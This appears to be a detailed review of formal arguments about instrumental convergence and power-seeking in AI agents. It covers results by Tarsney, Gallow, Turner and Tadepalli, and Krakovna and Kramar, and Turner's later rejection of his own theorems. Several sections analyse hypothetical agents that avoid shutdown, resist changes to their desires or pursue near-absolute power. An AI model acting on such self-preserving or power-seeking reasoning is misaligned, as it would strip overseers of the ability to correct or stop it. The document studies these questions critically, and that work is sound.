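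The two positions offer different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds only a few outcomes good wants to make those more likely. To predict which position an agent will choose, a forecaster needs to know something about how its goals came about, and the appeal to ignorance was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

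### When near-absolute power is within reach

The difficulty shrinks if one option gives the agent almost complete control. If the tree had a third position in which the agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, the agent would get 1 there, and no utility function would make another position better.

An agent is unlikely to be able to guarantee an outcome, but expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities. If the third position gives the agent's chosen outcome a 95% probability and splits the rest equally between the other two, its expected utility is 0.95 + 0.025m. This is always higher than the boost's, and higher than the veto's unless m is above about 0.947. With independent uniform utilities, a random agent therefore chooses near-absolute power about 95% of the time.

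The remaining agents prefer the veto, but because the power is near-absolute, they gain very little by turning it down, at most 0.025. Some permitted distributions consist almost entirely of such agents, so even when the power is near-absolute, no forecast holds for every distribution.

The downside of trying for power also matters. An agent with m = 1/2 gets 3/4 from the veto, so if a failed attempt at absolute power would leave it with its worst outcome, it should make the attempt only when the chance of success is above 3/4. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about agents with superhuman abilities and a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have many rivals, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

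Tarsney leaves two other gaps. First, an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power, in which case no ranking can be absolutely convergent. He suggests that a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent should consider a liking for power just as likely as a dislike of it, so the weaker grades of convergence might still hold. Second, power in his sense needn't come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way are more likely to have to take power from one another.

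### Gallow's three biases

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also assumes random goals but still finds little support for a catastrophic conclusion. Gallow first distinguishes Goal Realization from Goal Pursuit, a distinction Thorstad also emphasises in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. For example, a billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

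Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to each "world", a complete way things might turn out. His distribution over these numbers also meets three conditions, but they differ from Tarsney's. The expected number is the same for every world, numbers above and below this average are equally likely, and learning how much Sia values some worlds reveals nothing about how much she values the others. He then asks whether, given a menu of n acts, there is any act she would choose with a probability above 1/n.

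Gallow proves that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each symmetric around the same average, and the weights add up to zero, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds however elaborate the acts are. But when Sia has more than two options, they need not all be equally likely to be best, and Gallow finds three biases.

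The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Here he assumes in addition that the numbers follow the same normal distribution for every world. He also assumes that two acts never lead to the same world, because Sia may care about the act itself. She might, for instance, prefer not to interrupt her calculation of π in order to repurpose humanity's atoms. The spread of her possible expected utilities for an act A is then proportional to

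√(P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + …)

where P(W) is the probability that A leads to world W. Averaging over many worlds pulls the expected utility towards the middle, so an act with scattered consequences is less often the best on the menu, and less often the worst.

Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, a second makes two worlds equally likely, and a third makes four equally likely. Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, as in one of Gallow's illustrations. Gallow also proves that Sia chooses each act on a menu of n with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts this minimum is 25%, so no act's probability can exceed 50%, however little the act leaves to chance.

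Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. Changing them leads to one possible world, and keeping them lets her choose the better of two. If the values of the three worlds are independent and identically distributed, there is a two-in-three chance that the best is one where she kept her desires.

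The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, Sia might be offered five prizes, one a day. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If the prizes' values are independent and identically distributed, the first has a one in five chance of being the best, so she waits with 80% probability. The bias exists whether she commits to a complete plan at the start or predicts her later choices and plans around them, though its size may differ.

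### Why Gallow finds the biases too weak

A preference for having more choices can lead an agent to risk death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same decision again. Only one of her plans starts with the safe option and all the others start with roulette, so other things being equal she will probably play. The chance of surviving ten rounds is only 16%.

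This result requires Sia to care about the different histories that lead to her survival or death. If she cared only about whether she ended up alive, the extra rounds would add no new outcomes for her to want, and she would be equally likely to take the safe option or to play. As in Turner and colleagues' theorems, the result depends on which differences we allow an agent to care about.

Gallow doubts that the other biases point towards human extinction either. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, which could make the plan less predictable than the alternatives. Other agents also tend to force decisions on Sia, so she could have fewer choices without them. The bias towards keeping her desires is the most worrying, and he accepts that she may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires.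 But people may also be useful to her, depending on what she wants.

He adds that an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a related point, that an AI system might want power but not enough to seek humanity's extinction, just as states seek power without destroying all their competitors.

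Gallow's conclusion is limited too, because he doesn't put probabilities on the decisions Sia will face. He therefore can't say how often the biases will matter or which will prevail when they conflict. He shows that random desires and rationality don't by themselves make catastrophe the default outcome. Premises about the situations advanced agents will face, such as Tarsney's point about near-absolute power, could still make catastrophe likely.

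### Single plans and sets of plans

Gallow's claim that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts is compatible with Tarsney's claim that random agents favour more powerful positions. Gallow compares two fixed acts or two complete plans, while Tarsney compares the best plan available from each of two positions. A position that offers more plans is more likely to include the better one, just as a person holding ten tickets in a fair raffle is more likely to win than a person holding one, even though every ticket has the same chance.

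Readers made this objection when Gallow posted a draft online. One imagined an agent that makes a million successive changes to the world. It can make small changes throughout, or improve its technology first and then make larger changes. A particular plan of the first kind is as likely to beat a particular plan of the second kind as to lose to it, but nearly all of the best plans could still begin by improving technology. The reader proposed comparing first steps instead of whole plans.

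Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict here. If better technology gives Sia more choices later, more plans begin with it, which makes Sia more likely to choose it, but those plans are also less predictable, which has the opposite effect. He said he had no idea which effect would be larger. The reader answered that both effects would disappear if the environment were predictable and the agent had the same number of choices whatever it did first.

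In that version, whether better technology has an advantage depends on what the agent values. If each complete history has its own independent value, better technology has no advantage, because the same number of histories follow each first step. If the agent cares only about the final state of the world, and better technology lets it reach more final states, better technology is more often the right first step.

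Tarsney's results depend on the same choice. If two acts can never lead to the same outcome, no position offers all the lotteries that another does, so his arguments from inclusion and interiority don't apply. In that case, an agent that survives and does nothing doesn't reach the same outcome as it would if it were destroyed, because the two histories differ. Permuted inclusion can still apply, but it guarantees only weak convergence.

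Other readers objected to the independence assumption. They argued that an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly, so learning how much it values one tells us something about others. Dropping the assumption can strengthen or weaken Gallow's biases. In the choice about changing desires, suppose Sia cares only about which prize she gets. Half the time she prefers b and keeps her desires, and otherwise she is indifferent. If she tosses a coin when indifferent, the overall probability that she keeps her desires rises from 2/3 to 3/4. If she instead cares only about whether her desires change, it falls to 1/2. In the game with five prizes, the probability of waiting falls from 80% to close to 50% if she values the last four prizes almost equally.

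When another reader doubted that the models matched reality, Gallow agreed that the part to question was his probability distribution over desires, but he asked critics to say which distribution he should use instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, to be charitable to the thesis he was testing. Defenders of the default expectation also need a distribution before they can say how strong the tendency is.

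*A timing problem for instrumental convergence (2025)* also challenges the bias towards keeping desires. Rationality about means requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. The paper argues that an agent which abandons a goal doesn't break this requirement, since it no longer has the goal for which it failed to take the means. If so, rationality about means doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow's model avoids the problem by assuming that Sia judges a change of desires by what she wants before the change.

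### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's thesis also relies on the idea that resources promote almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that this claim is incomplete until we say what the alternative is. On what he considers the best probability-based account of promotion, an action promotes a goal only relative to another action, by making success more likely than the other would.

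Almost any agent does better by acquiring extreme resources than by acquiring none, but this is dangerous only if those are its only options, and agents will often be able to acquire a moderate amount. The argument for danger therefore requires that extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate resources do, which Sharadin thinks is false. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and a person who wants to be middle-class may be worse off with the million.

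Sharadin's examples show that many goals don't call for unlimited resources, but not what proportion of an advanced agent's goals would be like this. He replies that defenders have given no reason to expect a large proportion of demanding goals, and that they can't assume one while claiming to know nothing about what the agent wants. Tarsney's framework allows for both kinds of goal. A million dollars gives the gum buyer more power by inclusion, but the additional lotteries don't help with buying gum, so someone with no other goal has no reason to give anything up or take a risk to get them.

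### A starting expectation

The default-expectation argument is therefore about what to believe about an agent before learning much about it. It doesn't imply that an agent's goals are drawn at random from all possible goals. Tarsney writes that he has not argued that the goals of actual future agents will be random or close to it. He adds that those agents could predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

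Its forecast also applies only to some choices. If one option includes everything that another offers, a random agent is more likely to take the first, though the probability may be only slightly above one half. Between options like the veto and the boost, the three conditions give no reason to expect one choice over the other. How much an agent would give up or risk for power depends on how its goals are distributed, and Tarsney leaves the search for a well-motivated distribution to future work.

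Two forecasters can accept all of this mathematics and still disagree about a particular agent. One may keep the starting expectation because the agent's training seems to reveal so little about its goals, while the other may think that its training data and behaviour in tests already make some goals much more probable than others. Gallow considers this an empirical question and calls for research into which desires future AI systems are likely to have, and whether they will have desires at all.

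## The view that the results extend to trained agents

A starting expectation based on ignorance leaves out what training does to an agent. Two papers try to account for training, and each drops one assumption of the 2021 theorems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent makes the best possible choice, but still counts every rearrangement of a reward function. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar) drops the assumption that the agent might have any goal and counts only goals that fit its behaviour in training, but it still assumes the agent acts optimally on its goal.

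### Retargetability

In the 2021 proof, swapping the rewards of two corridors turns every reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. The argument works as long as the agent's behaviour changes in the right way after the swap, even if the agent doesn't find the best option.

To state this generally, Turner and Tadepalli write p(X | θ) for the probability that a decision procedure with parameter θ brings about an outcome in the set X. The parameter may be a utility function that the agent consults, a reward function that developers use in training, or just a number. As with reward functions, the orbit of a parameter is the set of all its rearrangements.

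Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every parameter that makes A more probable than B into one that makes B more probable than A. In every orbit, at least as many parameters then make B more probable than A as make A more probable than B, for the same reason as in the 2021 proof.

The multiple form of the condition requires n rearrangements for each orbit, which must meet three conditions:

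1. Each of them turns every parameter in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The resulting parameters all belong to the set under consideration, which may leave out some parameters as implausible.
3. Two different rearrangements never give the same parameter, even from different starting points.

The main theorem is that every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A. The proof matches each parameter that favours A with n parameters that favour B, without using any of them twice. Leaving out ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in the orbit favour B.

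The 2021 paper left open whether many different swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and this result shows that they do. If going right offers 500 separate copies of the options on the left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as going left.

The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on its conditions. Anyone who wants to apply it to a training method must first show that changing the reward redirects the agents the method produces, and counting reward functions can't show that.

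### Three outcomes

The paper's simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills him, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the two fruits. If a utility function gives the endings 10, 5 and 0 in some order, its orbit has six members. The table shows which set is more probable under these six functions for several ways of choosing an ending.

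| How the agent chooses | Death more probable | Fruit more probable | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Picks at random, ignoring utility | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always picks death | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A Boltzmann-rational agent picks an outcome worth u with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where a higher temperature T means noisier choices. At T = 1, the outcome worth 10 gets 99.3% of the probability, so the agent almost always picks the best outcome. At T = 20, the best outcome gets only 42% and the other two share 58%, so the agent is more likely than not to pick fruit under all six utility functions.

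A satisficing agent picks at random among the outcomes worth at least some threshold, here 3. Two outcomes always meet the threshold. In four of the six cases, one of them is death, so death and fruit are equally likely. In the other two cases, the agent always gets fruit. A caption in the paper gives the share of cases that strictly favour fruit as two thirds for this agent too, but the probabilities listed with it give one third, with the rest tied. The theorem still holds because no case favours death.

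Even an agent that picks the worst outcome avoids death in four cases out of six, because fruit covers two outcomes and death only one. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on the agent doing well by its own standard. The paper proves a general version for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. If B contains n copies of A, and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged, such a procedure favours B for at least n times as many utility functions as it favours A. This result covers an agent that takes the best of a few randomly drawn options, and one that picks at random from the top tenth.

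The agent that always picks death isn't retargetable, because changing its utility function makes no difference. The agent that picks at random also ignores its utility function, but it trivially meets the condition for retargetability because it never makes death more probable than fruit.

The result also depends on how the parameter controls the agent. In another of the paper's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if it is 1 and gets fruit otherwise. He survives for five of the six values. If he got fruit only for 6 and died otherwise, he would survive for only one, although his options would be the same.

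"Favours" is a weak word here too, because an agent that dies 49% of the time counts as favouring survival. A ratio of parameters therefore doesn't measure how likely the agent is to survive under any one of them.

The ratios can even go round in a circle, as one reader pointed out in an online discussion of the paper. Suppose the parameter has three settings, and the agent chooses between X, Y and Z with these probabilities:

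| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

X is more probable than Y in two of three settings, Y is more probable than Z in two, and Z is more probable than X in two. Each comparison satisfies the theorem's inequality with a factor of 2, but together they form a cycle, so they don't rank the options. The reader proposed comparing probabilities averaged over the orbit, which can't produce a cycle, and suspected that the paper's main cases already pass this stricter test.

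### Actions and outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge* to get closer to trained agents. In this Atari game, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Learning algorithms have great difficulty with it because rewards are rare. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump.

Suppose the player has five possible first actions and will die unless it goes down the ladder. If the parameter gives a reward to each first action, an agent that picks the most rewarding action usually picks one of the other four and dies. If the parameter instead gives a reward to each final outcome, the agent usually goes down and lives, because most outcomes lie beyond the ladder. The theorem applies in both cases and gives opposite predictions.

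A forecaster therefore has to know whether a change in the reward redirects the agent's individual moves or the final outcome it pursues. A reward for individual moves may change which moves the agent makes without making it care where they lead. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of retargetability less worrying and less useful in practice. The survival prediction requires an agent that developers can redirect from one final outcome to another.

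### What the paper proves about *Montezuma's Revenge*

Only one of the proofs about the game concerns learning, and it covers just the first action. An algorithm tries the five actions over 100 rounds, records the reward for each, and then settles on the action with the highest recorded reward. In each round it explores with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. An action always gives the same reward, so one try is enough to learn its value. The chance that the algorithm never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is 0.6% when ε is 20%, so it almost always learns the best action. If that action is going down, swapping its reward with that of any of the other four leads the algorithm to choose that other action instead, so reward functions that lead it to another action outnumber those that lead it down by at least four to one.

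This is a real learning procedure, and its result doesn't have to be optimal. But it makes a single choice among five actions and stores one value for each, with no neural network that has to generalize from one situation to another.

The other proofs are about leaving the first room. One covers reward functions that can assign any number to each screen the player might see at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves, because there are more rooms, scores and collections of items. An agent that maximises the reward for the final screen therefore leaves under most of these functions. The factor n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

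Such reward functions look like random noise to a person, so the paper also considers a more natural kind that assigns a number to each of the four types of item. If the player stays in the first room, it can end with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can also end with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. When all four values are positive, at least three times as many reward functions in an orbit are maximised by leaving the room as by staying.

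Both results describe an agent that finds the best ending, as exhaustive search would. The argument is informal for neural network policies trained by reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli infer from published scores that DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never picks up the first key. If so, no choice of item values could lead it out of the room, and it isn't retargetable in this respect.

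They next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where the player could get a sword. They argue that if the trained player stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, since otherwise it would have left, so swapping the two values should make it leave. This assumes that the player knows how to get the sword and acts on the values developers chose. In the paper's version, the player can also end with both items, so a player that always found the best ending would leave under either set of values.

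In "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" (2022), Turner and Tadepalli say they suspect that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. Suppose a game-playing agent is rewarded only for being in the initial state. It learns to stay put. If developers move the reward to the end of the game, a weak algorithm still makes no progress, while a strong one learns to win. Developers want algorithms that they can direct at many tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli think this flexibility produces power-seeking tendencies. They wrote that the agents of the time were not dangerous because those agents could not learn such complex sequences of actions at all.

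### Where learned policies may fail the condition

The paper excludes the reward function that gives zero for everything. Rearranging zeros changes nothing, and without a reward the network's bias keeps the player in the first room, so the condition fails. This exception is small, but the same problem arises whenever training produces the smaller outcome for reasons unrelated to the reward, because rearranging the reward then won't change the outcome.

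Limited exploration can also cause this. In Turner's example, a learner has a trillion actions to choose from. Two lead to chocolate, half of the rest lead to candy, and the other half lead to a hug. A reward for chocolate is as easy to write down as a reward for candy, but a learner with a modest number of tries will almost certainly never find the chocolate, so swapping the two rewards doesn't swap what it learns. With unlimited tries, it would find the best action and the usual theorems would apply.

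Turner names imitation learning as another exception. A system trained to copy demonstrations has no utility function for developers to rearrange, and it is biased towards the behaviour in its data. This matters for language models, because pretraining is a form of imitation. Later reinforcement learning may make them more retargetable, but that depends on how much it can change what they learned in pretraining.

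Researchers can test this condition by training agents in a simulated environment under different reward functions and checking whether their final behaviour changes accordingly. They can't try every reward function, but if reasonable changes to the reward fail to redirect the agents, retargetability through the reward doesn't explain any tendency they share.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate about how real agents will behave. They suggest that a very capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different rewards may instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If so, they write, advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. They also conjecture that a procedure that converges on another procedure with this tendency will usually acquire the tendency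 itself after a finite number of steps.

### Goals that fit the training

Most possible reward functions are ones no developer would choose. Krakovna and Kramar avoid this problem by taking the training reward as fixed and asking which goals the agent might have learned from it.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" divides an environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's actions in the visited states are the best available. The agent's goal may be any member of this set, and needn't be the reward function that developers used.

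They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin in a level. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level. The trained behaviour is therefore optimal for both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end, so both goals belong to the set. The two goals require different behaviour when the coin is elsewhere, and in the experiment the agent ran past the coin to the end.

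The definition includes many goals. In a game that never ends, a function that gives every state the same reward belongs to the set, because it makes every action equally good. More importantly, the training data don't constrain rewards in states the agent never visited, so rearranging only those rewards in a compatible goal produces another goal that fits everything the agent did in training. The counting theorem can therefore be applied to these rearrangements, even though developers chose the training reward with care.

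### The shutdown choice

The agent now arrives in a new state, where one action shuts it down. Shutting down leads to a final state whose reward the agent collects once. The other actions lead to states the agent can keep revisiting, such as a room where it can stay. All rewards are zero or more.

Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to one of those states. If it can reach a room in one step and stay there, V = 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. For any state that the agent can keep revisiting, V grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The proof applies to states for which V is greater than 1, and uses a swap:

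1. Suppose shutdown is best under some compatible goal. Its reward must be at least V times the room's reward, so it is larger than the room's reward.
2. Exchange the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger reward V times by entering the room, or the smaller reward once by shutting down. Shutdown is no longer best.
3. Both states are new to the agent, so the exchange doesn't affect what was best in training, and the new goal is also compatible.

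With n such rooms there are n swaps, and each puts the large reward in a different room. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that, ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If training selects a compatible goal uniformly at random, this share is the probability that the agent avoids shutdown.

### A warehouse and a new building

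Suppose developers train a robot in a small warehouse. From the entrance, it can go to the correct shelf or the wrong shelf, and it stays at whichever one it reaches. They reward it for reaching the correct shelf, and it learns to go there. Its behaviour is consistent with any goal that gives the correct shelf at least as much reward as the wrong one.

The robot then starts work in a different building, from which it can't return to the warehouse. In the lobby it can shut down, or enter room A, B or C and stay there. Four goals give a reward of 1 to the correct shelf, 1 to exactly one of the four new final states, and 0 to everything else. The robot behaves identically in the warehouse under all four. In the new building it shuts down under one and enters a room under the other three. Since n is 3, the theorem guarantees a fraction of at least three quarters, and the fraction in this orbit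 is exactly three quarters when we hold the warehouse rewards fixed.

If room C were one step further away, at the end of a corridor, V would be γ/(1 − γ), and room C would count towards n only for γ above one half. More rooms are worth walking to for a more patient agent, so the guarantee becomes stronger as γ rises.

Other rewards give much more extreme results. Suppose the goal assigns 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order, to shutdown and the three rooms, with γ = 0.9. Even if shutdown gets the 4, the robot receives it only once, while it can collect at least 30 by staying in the room worth 3. It avoids shutdown in all 24 cases, compared with 18 in the opening example, where the agent kept receiving the shutdown state's reward forever. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with a probability of only 1 in 4,000.

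The result reverses if the rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4. The robot loses at least 10 by staying in any room and at most 4 by shutting down, so it shuts down in all 24 cases. The result therefore depends on the requirement that rewards be zero or more. In this model, an agent receives nothing after it shuts down, so it has a reason to shut down if the goal's zero point is high enough that every further step has a negative reward.

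### What the theorem assumes

Several assumptions have come up along the way. The complete list is:

- The agent learns a goal, which the paper treats as a reward function, and acts optimally on it both in training and at the new choice.
- Training selects this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is patient enough for at least one lasting state to be worth more than a single visit.
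- It can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training.
- Shutdown leads with certainty to one final state, which the agent never visited in training and whose reward it collects once.
- Without shutting down, the agent can be sure of reaching at least one state that it can revisit forever.

Krakovna and Kramar call most of these simplifications and would like later work to relax them. The last one must hold for several lasting states for the result to be informative. With only one, n is 1, and the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

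The single shutdown state matters for the same reason. As with the 2021 theorems, the result weakens if the agent's goal can distinguish several ways of being shut down.

The argument appears to need a condition that the paper doesn't list. Suppose the warehouse had a door to room A that the robot never opened. A goal with a very large reward for room A would have made opening the door the best action, so leaving it shut would rule that goal out, even though the robot never saw the room. The agent's behaviour leaves rewards for unvisited states unconstrained only if the agent couldn't have reached those states during training, or if we compare its actions only with alternatives that training covered.

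Training on shutdown would also change the result. If the robot had often been asked to stop in the warehouse, and had stopped, its compatible goals would include only those under which stopping was best there. The shutdown state would no longer be new, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Whether the robot would also stop in the new building would depend on how it generalised from the warehouse.

The forecast depends most on the assumption of a uniform draw. If training in the warehouse were nine times as likely to produce the goal that rewards shutdown as each of the other three, the probability that the robot shuts down would be 75%. The theorem doesn't need the draw to be uniform, but it does need the swapped goals to be about as probable as the originals, and the compatible set alone doesn't show that they are.

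### How much of the inference each paper covers

The inference from theorem to forecast had four steps. The two papers deal with different parts of it.

| Step | Turner and Tadepalli | Krakovna and Kramar |
|---|---|---|
| From a proportion of reward functions to the reward that developers specify | Not covered; every rearrangement counts once | Not needed; the training reward is fixed |
| From that reward to a learned objective | Bypassed; the condition links reward to behaviour directly | Assumed; the agent learns a goal, drawn uniformly from the compatible set |
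| From the objective to behaviour in new situations | Covered only if changing the reward also redirects behaviour there | Proved for one choice, if the agent acts optimally on its goal |
| From that behaviour to harmful power-seeking | Speculation | Not covered; the agent avoids one shutdown action |

Combining the papers still leaves some gaps. Turner and Tadepalli's condition would make the second step unnecessary, but the five-action case is the only one in which they prove that a learner meets it. Krakovna and Kramar's argument doesn't need a random training reward, but it still relies on randomness in how training selects a goal.

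### Turner's objection and the replies

Turner, who by then regretted his own work on power-seeking, criticised the second paper in an online discussion. He objected to its assumption that a trained network learns a reward function and then maximises it, not to its mathematics. Developers use rewards to calculate updates to the network, and he saw no reason to expect the network to end up scoring each observation internally, in a way consistent with past rewards, and trying to maximise the discounted sum of those scores. He thought evidence from trained networks already counted against this, so he considered the assumption a more serious problem than a simplification that later work could relax.

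Krakovna agreed that it was a strong assumption, which might not hold, that the agent learns a goal from the compatible set. Another participant defended the result by arguing that an agent can behave optimally for some reward function even if nothing inside it corresponds to that function, just as a moving object has momentum whatever people call it. On this reading, the theorem requires only that the agent's behaviour fits a compatible goal. Krakovna accepted this and said she had meant "internal representation" broadly, to include implicit representations of features that the agent favours.

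Turner replied that one can find a reward function to fit almost any behaviour after the fact, but that this doesn't help predict the behaviour. He pointed to an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. The compatible set puts no limit on rewards in new mazes, so most of its members would send the agent neither to the cheese nor to the corner. The agent tended to go to the corner and then look for cheese there. A uniform draw from the set gave this result almost no probability, but Turner had predicted it by guessing informally that the agent would pursue obvious correlates of past reward.

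Krakovna conceded that the compatible set doesn't generally predict how a network will generalise, but argued that it can still predict power-seeking, because avoiding shutdown serves so many of the goals in the set. She also thought that pursuing correlates of past reward was a kind of compatible goal, and expected an agent with such motivations to show some power-seeking.

This reply has some merit, because a prediction that most goals share can survive a change in their probabilities that would undermine a prediction about one destination. In the warehouse example, the robot would probably still avoid shutdown even if training strongly favoured room A. But the reply works only if training doesn't favour goals that make shutdown attractive, and the maze result shows that training can concentrate on a tiny part of the compatible set. Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from the paper's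 assumptions but denied that they are probable. He still expected some instrumental convergence in agents with other kinds of goals, but thought the paper gave no valid argument for it.

They also disagreed about language models. Krakovna said the result was about standard reinforcement learning and not meant for language models, though some version might hold after fine-tuning. Turner at first saw no formal assumption that excluded fine-tuning, but later added that someone had pointed one out. The paper's setup has no penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities, and developers often use one when they fine-tune language models. He agreed that the result wouldn't apply when they do.

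The penalty makes the best policy depend on the original model as well as on the reward. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Suppose a model originally agrees to shut down 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, and fine-tuning gives refusal a reward 2β higher than shutdown. The fine-tuned model still shuts down 93% of the time. If developers swap the two rewards, it shuts down 99.9% of the time. Swapping the rewards doesn't redirect this model from shutdown to refusal, so the step on which both papers rely fails here. Refusal would become the more probable response only if its reward were more than 4.6β higher.

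## The view that they say nothing about trained agents

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the 2021 theorems, no longer accepts the way many readers used them. In 2024 he joked that he was an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers on them, and said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He doesn't dispute the proofs, but he objects that they describe the best policies for a reward function, while training uses reward to adjust a network and may leave it with quite different aims.

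### Turner's change of mind

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection with Turner in an online exchange, when Turner was still defending the theory. Ngo thought it misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. He suggested that the optimal policy for a human would be whatever arrangement of neurons best served reproduction, and that a person who had it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. We can learn nothing from that policy about how people actually behave.

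Turner answered that a simplified model is a sensible place to start, as when a physicist begins with a spherical cow and then adds the details that matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications change the problem being studied. In his version of the joke, the physicist can make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite mass. The model then implies that the cow swallows the hill, although it seems to imply that the cow rolls down it. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only when the task is very simple.

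Ngo also argued that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the reward functions developers might write. Suppose gradient descent easily produces agents that follow rules and rarely produces agents that plan for outcomes. Training on almost any reward function would then produce an agent that scores well but has none of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed.

Turner disagreed at the time, but he has since added a note to the exchange in which he admits that Ngo was right and that not listening to him was a serious error. He still finds the theorems interesting as results about utility functions inside an agent, defined over whatever the agent represents when it plans, but not as results about optimal policies for a training reward.

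Turner now thinks his 2021 paper with colleagues, which modelled highly intelligent agents as optimal policies, very badly confuses reward with an agent's goal. He thinks his 2022 paper with Tadepalli does so less, because it also covers utility functions and learned policies.

### What a policy-gradient step does

The technical reason for his change of mind lies in how training uses reward. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the agent makes an attempt at a task, and the software then changes the network's parameters θ as follows:

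θ ← θ + α × R × (sum over the attempt's steps of ∇ log π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Engineers choose the step size α, and R is the total reward for the attempt. R and α both multiply the gradient, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the step size.

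Take a network with a single parameter z, which goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and otherwise goes left. The gradient is 1 − p if it goes right and −p if it goes left. The table shows one step from z = 0, where the two actions are equally likely, with α = 1.

| Action taken | Reward | Change in z | New probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1 | 73% |
| Right | 1 | +0.5 | 62% |
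| Right | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Right | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Left | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |

Suppose an agent's network consists of one number, z, the strength of its tendency to go right. If going right always earns a reward of 1 and going left earns 0, training raises z every time the agent goes right, and eventually the agent almost always does. The network has no input that carries the reward and nowhere to represent it, so if someone swapped the two rewards after training ended, the agent would keep going right.

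Averaged over both actions, a step changes z by

α × p(1 − p) × (reward for right − reward for left)

The size of the update depends on what the agent already does, because the factor p(1 − p) is 250 times smaller when the agent goes right once in a thousand tries than when it goes right half the time.

The average change also depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it the same. This matters for Krakovna and Kramar's result about shutdown, which reverses if the agent's goal gives negative rewards instead of positive ones. In this example, the training signal gives no reason to expect any particular zero point in whatever goal the agent acquires.

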